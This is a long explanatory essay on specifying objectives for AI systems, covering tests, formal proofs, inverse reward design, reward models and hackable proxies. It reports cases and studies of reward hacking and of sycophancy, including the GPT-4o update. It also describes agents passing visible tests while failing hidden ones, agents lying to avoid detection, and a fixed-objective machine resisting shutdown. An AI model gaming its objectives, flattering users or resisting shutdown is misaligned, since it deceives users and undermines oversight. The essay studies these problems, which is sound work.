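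A stronger kind of test states a property that must hold for every input, and a tool checks it on thousands of random lists. *The Specification Spectrum* uses the property that no number in the result is larger than the next one. A program that always returns an empty list would pass this test without sorting anything. The table adds the tests one at a time and shows, at each step, a wrong program that passes all the tests so far.

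| Test added | A wrong program that still passes |
|---|---|
| The two examples | Returns the two stored answers, and an empty list for anything else |
| Each result is in ascending order | The same program |
| Each result is as long as the input | Returns the two stored answers, and a list of zeros of the right length for anything else |
| Each result has the same numbers as the input, each equally often | None, on the lists tested |

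Even the last row depends on how the user writes the test. In Python, a function receives the original list and can change it. A program could empty that list and return another empty list, and the two would match if the test compared them afterwards. To catch this, the user has to copy the list before calling the function.

The tests also don't measure speed. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one passes on short lists, but it would be far too slow for 20 different numbers, which have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. And no test can show that the user wanted the largest number first.

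A good model will still sort the list properly with little help from the tests, because it has learned what people mean by sorting. Tests matter more when the request is unusual or the model has to guess at something the user didn't mention. Podcast Alpha reports an example from Karpathy's 2026 talk, in which an agent tried to match customers' accounts at the payment company Stripe with their Google accounts by email address. This fails for anyone who pays with one address and signs in with another, but the program will pass the tests if every invented customer in them has a single address.

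Programmers who write plain-language instructions still rely on objectives. The model can fill the gaps in a request largely because its developers trained it on objectives, including many graders that run tests. The user's own tests are also an objective, since they score the code as pass or fail, and an agent that keeps editing until they pass is optimizing that score. Such agents sometimes pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. The people who moved Anthropic's code to Rust wrote instructions but also had to decide what counted as a correct result.

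### Formal specifications and proofs

The strictest version of this view replaces the tests with a formal specification, a statement in mathematical logic of what the program must do. The programmer or a model then writes the program together with a proof that it meets the statement, and a small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. For sorting, the specification could be:

For every list L, sort(L) is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as L, each equally often.

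These are the ordering and same-numbers tests from the table, but they now apply to every list, not just a few thousand. A program with stored answers has no valid proof, because it returns the wrong result for some lists.

*Why Don't People Use Formal Methods* draws distinctions that are easy to miss when a program is called "verified". Writing a specification is separate from verifying that something meets it. Verification may apply to the code or only to an abstract design, and a proof about a design doesn't show that the code follows it. Verification can also be partial. For example, a program that returns an empty list for every input can be proved to return its results in ascending order.

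Even a full proof covers only what is in the specification. The specification above doesn't limit running time, so the program that tries every order satisfies it. It also doesn't require the program to preserve the original list. If the user wanted the largest number first, a program proven to meet this specification would still sort the list in the wrong order. The proof also relies on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the numbers. For example, a proof about whole numbers of any size may not hold on a machine that stores them in 64 bits.

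For many programs, nobody could write a single complete specification. Panchekha, a researcher who has formally specified web page layout, calls a program with a single end-to-end specification "an unusual special case". The Fibonacci numbers are one, because two starting values and an addition rule define them completely. A web page, by contrast, also has to look right. Most programs have many partial specifications at different levels.

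Brooker describes an attempt by Amazon colleagues to connect the two kinds of language. A model translates a written policy into formal logic, software checks the result for contradictions, and the customer reviews the rules and some automatically generated test cases. The software can then apply the rules exactly, but it relies on the customer's review to catch any that differ from what the customer meant. Brooker's colleagues compare this review to reviewing code.

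## The view that objectives should be inferred from people

Programmers have to state what they want, whether as a score, a request or a logical formula, and someone has to notice if the statement is wrong. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks this is a bad arrangement for capable machines. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he calls giving a system a fixed, known objective to optimise the "standard model" of AI. He argues that this approach will become untenable in real applications because people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines that are uncertain about the objective and learn about it from people.

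### Russell's case for uncertainty

Russell gives an everyday example in a 2020 interview on the Mindscape podcast, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. A passenger who says "take me to the airport" doesn't mean that the driver should get there whatever happens. If a bridge has collapsed, a human driver won't make a 200-mile detour that arrives an hour after the flight has left, but a machine whose only objective is to reach the airport has no reason to give up.

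Adding the missing conditions one at a time may not help much. Russell imagines asking a very capable system to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The simplest way to do this is to get rid of the people who produce it. If the objective also forbids killing, the system could spend decades persuading people not to have children. Russell calls the standard model an engineering mistake because it "relies on perfection on the part of humans".

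Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* sets out three principles for a different kind of machine. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. "Preferences" here covers everything people care about in how the future goes.

Uncertainty about a plan's value to the user can give a machine a reason to ask permission. Suppose a plan has a 95% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 5% chance of being worth −100. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If being asked a question lowers the value to the user by 1, and the user can tell a good plan from a bad one, asking first has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, because the machine drops the plan if the user objects. If the machine were certain the plan was worth 10, it would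 calculate a value of 10 for acting and 9 for asking, so it wouldn't ask.

The same reasoning applies to an off switch. If a person reaches for it, that is evidence that the machine's plan is bad, so a machine that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to let them switch it off. If its objective were fixed, it would have a reason to stop them, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

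All this depends on the machine not becoming certain of something false. Russell says in the interview that this won't happen if its initial beliefs give some probability to every possible set of human preferences, which he admits is hard to achieve. People are also hard to learn from because they often don't know what they would like until they have tried it. Their preferences also change, so a machine might satisfy them by making them want things that are easier to provide. Russell thinks the gap between real people and the consistent people in the theory is probably the hardest conceptual part of his proposal.

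### Inverse reward design

If people are bad at writing rewards, a machine could still learn something from the rewards they write. This is the idea of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, a paper that Russell co-wrote. A designer usually has certain situations in mind when writing a reward and checks that it works there. The paper therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the true one:

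P(true | written, training setting) ∝ P(written | true, training setting) × P(true)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(true) is how probable the robot considered each possible true reward beforehand. The other factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability that a designer with that true reward would have written this one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

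P(written | true, training setting) ∝ exp(β × R)

R is the average true return of a robot that follows the written reward in the training setting. β measures how good the designer is at choosing a written reward that gives a high R. At β = 0 the designer picks a reward at random, and at a high β the designer nearly always picks one of the best available.

Suppose the training map has two routes to a target. One takes four steps, three of them on grass, and the other takes six steps on dirt. The designer can write one of two rewards, both of which deduct 1 for each step. She chooses the one that also deducts 2 for each grass cell, which sends the robot along the dirt. The other ignores grass and would send the robot across it.

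If she does mind grass that much, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the grass route −10. With β = 1, the probability that she would write the first reward is e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.98. If she doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is about 0.12. A robot that started with even odds should now be 89% sure that she minds grass.

Suppose the robot later comes across lava. The training map had none, so neither training route crosses it, and both probabilities are the same whatever lava is worth to the designer. The written reward gives lava no penalty, but this isn't evidence that she considers it harmless, so the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

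Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it considers a lava cell equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20, which averages to 0. On the new map, it can reach the target in four steps, one of them on lava, or in eight steps on dirt. The short route has an expected value of −4 and the long one −8, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava, just as it would if it took the written reward literally.

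Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case among the rewards it considers plausible. The short route could be worth −24, while the long one is worth −8 regardless of the reward for lava, so the robot takes the long route. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to some of the possible rewards can change which one is worst. In their tests, the best reference point was the terrain the robot would typically have met in training, which makes familiar routes the default.

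They tested this on small simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The method reliably avoided lava when the robot could identify the terrain types directly. It also worked in a harder version, where the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each cell and the designer had made no provision for lava. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the designer based the reward on those labels. The robot then had to match behaviour planned from the labels using a reward defined as a weighted sum of the raw measurements, which made it harder to work out how uncertain to be.

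Because of this caution, the robot would avoid the new terrain even if it were worth +20, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would go round a giant pot of gold. They suggest having the robot ask the designer about such cases. The method also requires the true reward to be among those the robot considers, and it has to solve a planning problem many times, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder elsewhere.

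The method also doesn't help when the written reward already fails in training. When the tile is worth 2, the agent hops on and off it in the setting the designer had in mind. Because the method assumes that written rewards work well in that setting, it would treat the hopping as evidence of what she wanted.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Russell's broader proposal is an assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share a reward but only the person knows what it is. For years researchers could solve such games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant couldn't see the house plan. It earned 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and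 lost 1 for each incorrect one.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because early guesses about where to put a block were usually wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues did better with a network that predicts the house and the person's next actions, and a search that uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. If a participant removed a block from a wall that was too high, the assistant often removed the other extra blocks.

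This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully without knowing the goal. But the assistant was uncertain only about which house the person wanted. The researchers had defined a good result as one that matches the plan block by block, and they had thousands of simulated games to score by that rule. It's harder to specify an equivalent rule for giving someone advice.

The permission calculation above can also help a language model decide whether to ask a question, with the model supplying the numbers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much the answer would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify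 asking.

On household planning tasks, the agent satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when they were set to reason for longer. The users in these tests were language models, so the results don't show how well the agent would understand real people.

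### Reward models

Most companies have adopted a simpler version of learning from people. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback, then using reinforcement learning to raise the score that model assigns. They describe this as separating "What?" from "How?" AlphaEvolve's designers later drew the same distinction, but in reward modeling a model learns the "What?"

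The proposal assumes that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, much as it can learn to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. It also assumes that judging a result is often easier than producing it. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still say which of two attempts looks more like one. Leike and colleagues said that success was not guaranteed.

For language models, the feedback usually consists of comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to a prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. Training then finds scores r(A) and r(B) that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, most often under a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

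P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores 1 higher, it predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 higher, 95% of the time. After training on enough comparisons, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has read, so training can use far more attempts than people could judge.

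The scores leave out much of what Russell wanted the machine to track. Two responses that split the annotators evenly get the same score whether everyone was indifferent or half strongly preferred one and half the other. The reward model also gives a response a single number even if its training data contained nothing like it.

### A learned reward is still a proxy

The main objection to reward models is that they measure what annotators choose, which may differ from what is good for the user. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackable proxies applies to learned rewards as much as to handwritten ones. A reward model learns its errors from data, so they may be harder to find than a bad line in a handwritten reward function.

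Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied one such error, a preference for responses that agree with the user. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method just described.) They added hints of a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

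Training can turn a small preference like this into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually maximise the score minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each response by e^(s × score), up to a constant, where s is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the original model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 1 more than every correction, the trained model will agree 40% of the time at s = 1 and 83% at s = 3.

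Shapira and colleagues also tested the effect by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers see this as some support for feedback from explicit rules, of which rubrics are one kind. They also derive a penalty for agreement that would cancel the effect, but it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training against the detector could exploit its mistakes too.

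### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale in April 2025, with the GPT-4o update that Grove discussed. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

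*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that before the release, OpenAI tried several candidates on a small share of users. One, known internally as HH, stood out because people preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off, because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI chose HH anyway because it had done well on the usual measurements. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

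OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users complained immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Teams then reviewed the components of HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

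Restoring the old version only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, including the one OpenAI restored. OpenAI kept that version for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, though HH itself was in use for only a few days. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating.

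OpenAI also said it would change its process by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to testers' impressions, and letting behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics were good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, but a chatbot that constantly flatters someone could still keep them satisfied for months.

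### The goblins

In its first statement, OpenAI also promised users a choice of personalities for ChatGPT. One of these, "Nerdy", led to a stranger and much less harmful fault, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming.

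The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality was instructed to use playful language, which explained part of the difference but not why the habit was growing from one model to the next.

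Investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

Training had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers reused the model's own responses as examples for later training. A response that scored well for playfulness might mention a goblin, and a model trained to imitate it would then mention goblins more often. A search of the training examples used for GPT-5.5 found many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs,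 though most mentions of them were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex for that model. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction prohibits talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

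OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward, so this case is a less clear failure of learning from people than the GPT-4o update. It is better evidence of how hard it can be to find an error in a reward. The unwanted behaviour was a single, easily counted word, but the company still took several months to trace it.

### Would uncertainty have helped?

Supporters of Russell's approach can reply that neither case tests it. In both, OpenAI learned or chose a score and then trained the model to raise it, which is still the standard model with a different source for the score. Laidlaw and colleagues make this criticism of RLHF in general, arguing that it doesn't encourage a model to remain uncertain about the user's goals, and that it discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single responses that people rate highly.

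Some researchers are trying to put the uncertainty back. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a standard reward model has no principled way to represent it, and propose predicting a range of possible scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a simple rule for using such an estimate:

cautious score = score − λ × uncertainty

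The designer chooses λ, which sets how much uncertainty lowers a response's score. With λ = 1, a strange response with a score of 8 and an uncertainty of 3 gets 5, so it ranks below an ordinary one with a score of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5, which gets 6.5. This is similar to the robot going round the lava. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain scores less influence during training, and reports less reward hacking and better responses on three human preference datasets.

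This should help with responses unlike anything the annotators saw. It probably wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o update, because flattery is not unusual and a reward model could correctly predict, with great confidence, that users would like it. The mistake was to assume that a response people like is a good one. To avoid it, a system would have to represent uncertainty about what a thumbs-up means, and somebody would have to specify how people's feedback can differ from what they want. Inverse reward design includes a simple model of this kind for designers, in which errors are random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors, such as a general fondness for flattery, to future work.

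The goblin case fits the reply better, since nobody at OpenAI wanted goblins and a system that could ask whether "playful" included them might have got a useful answer. But it would have had to ask at the right time, because when OpenAI's staff first saw the figures in November, they didn't think the goblins were worth worrying about.

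## Whether writing objectives can become an engineering discipline

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward signal through a one-off investigation. In older branches of engineering, a fault like this would often lead to a routine check that others could apply to their own designs. Some researchers think writing rewards could develop the same way. Others doubt that any method can make an imperfect objective safe when a strong search can use any means to raise it.

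### The case for a discipline

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, Dewey (2014) argued that designing rewards becomes more important and more difficult as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous. A designer can work out by hand the reward for each plan when an agent has only four moves on a grid, but an agent that can use a web browser has far more ways to raise its score, and its mistakes can affect people outside the laboratory. If Dewey is right, methods that work for today's agents may not be good enough for future ones.

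Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, used Dewey's term for a narrower problem. He assumed an evaluator that is smarter than the agent, makes good decisions and can spend as long as it likes on each attempt, and asked how it should score attempts so that an agent with a high score has also behaved well. This is still hard because the agent has information about how it produced its work and the evaluator may not. For example, an agent asked for an original drawing can cheat by copying one existing picture, but an evaluator may have to compare the drawing with every picture in existence to notice. Reward models rely on the assumption that judging a result is often easier than producing it, but judging is not easier in this case. Christiano suggested training agents to explain how they produced their work, and thought the problem was tractable.

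Most people now use the term more loosely. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Specification Gaming* treats "reward engineering" and "reward design" as synonyms. It also notes that introductory texts on reinforcement learning cover reward design only briefly, although the reward defines the problem the agent solves.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future brain-like AI, made the same complaint in December 2025 in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. By his estimate, a 300-page textbook has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. Yet the reward is a tiny piece of code with a huge effect. If a designer swaps the rewards in a board game, so that losing earns +1 and winning earns −1, the algorithm that would have become superhuman at winning becomes superhuman at losing.

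There is some systematic work to build on. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) surveys the techniques, and Devidze names three properties a reward should have. Invariance means that adding to or redesigning a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Interpretability means people can understand the reward, and informativeness means it helps the agent learn quickly. The tile worth 2 is informative and easy to understand, but fails on invariance because it makes hopping the best policy. A designer could check for this failure before training.

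However, designers who check for invariance are comparing a redesigned reward with the original and assuming that the original was right. They can find out that the tile has spoiled a good objective, but not whether the objective was good.

### The remedies of 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued early on that reward hacking is a subject for research and not just a series of individual blunders. They traced it to general causes. An agent usually sees only part of the result, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. A measure that normally goes with success may stop doing so once an agent optimizes for it. For example, a robot that cleans more uses more bleach, but if its reward depends on bleach use, it can pour the bottle down the drain. Some objectives reinforce themselves, as when a system shows popular advertisements in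 larger type, which makes them more popular. Finally, a computer has to calculate the reward, so an agent with enough access could alter the calculation.

If the causes are general, the remedies might be too. The paper proposed ten, and noted limits for eight of them:

| Remedy | How it works | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward function | A second agent looks for behaviour that scores highly but that a person would reject | It has to be more capable than the agent it checks |
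| Careful engineering | Designers test or formally verify parts of the system, and isolate the agent from its reward signal | It won't catch every bug |
| Reward capping | Designers set a maximum reward | A robot can still close its eyes to dirt |
| Counterexample resistance | Developers train a learned reward on inputs designed to fool it | It deals with only some kinds of hacking |
| Multiple rewards | Several proxies score the same behaviour | One trick may fool them all |
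| Reward pretraining | Developers fix the reward function before the agent starts acting | The reward can't improve afterwards |
| Variable indifference | The agent has no incentive to influence certain things, such as its own reward function | Designers may choose the wrong things |
| Trip wires | Designers leave a deliberate loophole and stop the agent if it uses it | A capable agent may avoid the trap and do less obvious harm |

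The other two were model lookahead, which penalises an agent for planning to overwrite its reward function, and adversarial blinding, which keeps it from learning how its reward is calculated.

The details of a remedy can decide whether it works. Amodei and colleagues warned, for example, that a designer might have to cap total reward rather than reward per step. In the grid example, a limit of 2 per step changes nothing, because each visit to the tile gives only 2, but a limit of 2 on the tile's total reward ends the hopping, because after one visit only the goal gives any more reward.

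The benefit of using several rewards depends on how the designer combines them. Suppose a flattering response scores 9 for user approval and 3 for accuracy, and an honest one scores 5 and 6. The averages are 6 and 5.5, so training on the average favours flattery. If the designer instead uses the lower of each response's two scores, the honest one wins by 5 to 3. Even this fails if the accuracy grader also gives flattery high scores. If three graders each accept 10% of bad responses, all three will accept only 0.1% of them when their mistakes are independent, but 10% when they make the same mistakes.

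Developers now use some of these remedies routinely. Reward models are a form of pretraining, and OpenAI scored GPT-4o with a combination of signals. The sycophantic update showed that developers who combine rewards also need some check on how the rewards interact. Amodei and colleagues had called their proposals preliminary and said a full solution seemed very difficult.

### No known reward for a powerful agent

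Byrnes wants a field of reward design partly because he thinks its most important problem is unsolved. He expects that a powerful reinforcement learning agent with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die, and he writes that "no one knows" what the right function would be.

One of his examples is a penalty for lying. A reward function can only penalise lies that are detected, so the penalty is for getting caught. Suppose a lie gains the agent 5, the penalty is 20, and the agent gets caught 10% of the time. The average return from lying is 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3, so the agent has an incentive to lie. A penalty of 60 lowers the return to −1. But if the agent learns to tell lies that are detected only 5% of the time, the return rises to 5 − 0.05 × 60 = 2. The larger penalty discourages lies that are easy to detect but leaves an incentive to tell lies that are harder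 to detect.

Byrnes sees some hope in the human brain. He thinks it also learns from rewards, such as pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry, and people often end up caring about one another. If researchers understood how these innate drives lead to compassion, they might be able to build something similar. Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much the brain relies on reinforcement learning. He calls for research on this but doesn't predict that it will succeed. He allows that there may be no reward function that makes a powerful agent care about people, and says this too would be good to know.

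He is mainly warning about future agents that learn far more from rewards than today's language models do, and he considers those agents much harder to make safe. One reader replied that the complaint applies to language models too, because most researchers study the effects of the few reward schemes already in use and rarely compare alternatives.

### A theorem about proxies

Byrnes's argument leaves open the possibility that someone will find a good enough proxy. Skalse and colleagues proved a result that limits what "good enough" can mean. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy return of a policy π, and J_true(π) its average true return. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which:

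J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A change from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes the real result worse.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. This makes the pair of rewards hackable. If the proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair is not hackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A result that the owner considers worse then never scores higher, although results that the owner values differently sometimes score the same.

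Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences between rooms also depends on the numbers. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 for every room. This is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (2) above the kitchen alone (1), while the owner prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5). Roughly, a designer can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail that the reward includes.

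Chance makes matters much worse. Consider three policies in the same house, with a proxy that pays 1 only when every room is clean:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean all three rooms | 1 | 3 |
| B: clean two rooms | 0 | 2 |
| C: clean nothing | 0 | 0 |

If these are the only policies, the rewards are unhackable. The proxy gives B and C the same return, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Now suppose the robot can also toss a fair coin to choose between A and C. Switching from B to the coin toss raises the average proxy return from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the average true return from 2 to 1.5.

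The coin can also be biased. If the robot follows A with probability p and C otherwise, the proxy return is p and the true return is 3p. For any p between 0 and 2/3, this mixture beats B on the proxy but has a lower true return. To remove this gap, the proxy would have to place B exactly two-thirds of the way from C to A, as the true reward does. The two would then rank every mixture of A, B and C the same way.

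The theorem extends this to all policies, including those that choose actions at random. Over this set, two rewards are unhackable only if one is trivial (every policy gets the same return) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies identically). A trivial proxy is useless, and a designer who could write an equivalent one wouldn't need a proxy.

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies. As long as at least two of the policies behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. In the table's example, a designer can find one by starting with a proxy identical to the true reward, with returns of 3, 2 and 0, and gradually lowering the return for B. The ranking stays the same until B reaches 0 and ties with C. The designer stops there, because lowering B further would make the proxy rank doing nothing above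 cleaning two rooms.

However, trained systems often do choose at random. A language model, for instance, assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and usually samples from them. Skalse and colleagues proved that the theorem still applies when we consider only policies with nearly the best proxy return, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because each set still contains a continuous range of policies.

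Skalse and colleagues also conclude that if a designer rewards a robot only for cleaning, that reward will be a hackable proxy for everything the owner cares about. They say that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

### How much the theorem rules out

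The theorem proves that a harmful change exists, but it doesn't prove that training will make that change. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also includes cases that hardly matter. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find that policy. They suggest that later work should consider how large a loss is and how likely training is to cause it. They wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

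The definition counts a pair of rewards as hackable whether a better search could fix the problem or would make it worse, and a designer needs to know which case they have. In the house example, the policy with the highest return under the all-or-nothing proxy is A, which is also the best policy in reality. If the search keeps improving and can find A, the coin toss is only a temporary setback. In the grid with the tile, the policy with the highest proxy return is the hopping, so improving the search makes the outcome worse.

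Because optimising a proxy freely comes with no guarantee, Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit either the possible policies or the optimisation. Google's engineers limited the possible policies when they let AlphaEvolve rank only the machines that could run a job.

Quantilisation is a way of doing the second. The system picks a policy at random from, say, the top-scoring 10%, instead of taking the one with the highest score. If one policy in a thousand is a hack and all the hacks score near the top, the highest-scoring policy could well be a hack, but a random choice from the top 10% will be one only 1% of the time. The drawback is that the system also passes over most of the best honest policies.

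Designers can also limit policies with constraints. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that should reach a goal while looking where it is told to, keeping out of lava and not running out of energy. With ordinary reward design, the designer turns each of the three requirements into a penalty and has to find weights that make the agent comply without giving up on the goal. Trying ten values for each weight means 1,000 combinations, or 10,000 with a fourth requirement. The thesis argues that this approach doesn't scale. In a constrained problem, the designer instead states a limit, such as "in lava for at most 1% of the time", and a suitable algorithm adjusts the weight during training.

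A limit of 1% is easier to choose than a weight of 0.37, and another person can check whether the agent has kept to it. But a constraint relies on measurements just as a reward does. Osei's robot, which hid dirt from a cheap sensor, could satisfy a limit on visible dirt without cleaning anything.

The theorem alone doesn't prevent reward design from becoming an engineering discipline, since no branch of engineering can prove that its products will never fail. But it does make bridge-building a poor model for reward design. Training makes any behaviour that raises the score more likely, including one that exploits a mistake, whereas the traffic on a bridge doesn't concentrate on the weakest joint. Computer security is a closer comparison because attackers also search for weaknesses. Its practitioners have built a discipline of reviews, tests and public reports, although they can't promise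 that nobody will break in.

### The parts of a mature practice

Established engineering fields generally share a set of habits, and each has a counterpart for rewards:

- **Requirements:** a written statement of what the designer wants, separate from the reward. For the grid, it might be "reach the goal in as few steps as possible".
- **Review:** someone other than the author looks for loopholes before training begins.
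- **Tests:** the designer scores some good and bad behaviour and checks that the good scores higher. The tile fails, because hopping scores higher than walking to the goal.
- **Regression checks:** the designer repeats the tests after every change, including a change to the discount factor or the environment.
- **Documentation:** a record of what each part of the reward is for, and of when and why it changed.
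- **Incident reports:** accounts of failures that are detailed enough for others to learn from.
- **Standards:** agreement on how much evidence a system needs before anyone uses it.

The first four are mostly technical. Designers have made the most progress where behaviour is easy to score, with sanity checks for driving rewards and tests of graders for language models. The other three depend on institutions.

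The most specific proposal for documentation is the Reward Report, which Thomas Gilbert and colleagues put forward in 2022. It records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective and how they will evaluate the result, and the designers update it as the system changes. A related policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), explains why designers so often change rewards. They may need a proxy, such as using the absence of accidents to measure good driving, or the original reward may come too rarely for the system to learn from.

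The policy paper's example of reward hacking shows how a written record could help. A designer penalises an agent for its squared distance from a goal inside a maze, and the agent learns to go round the maze instead of through it. The formula doesn't state the designer's assumption that the agent will stay inside the maze. If a Reward Report included it, a reviewer could ask what keeps the agent there.

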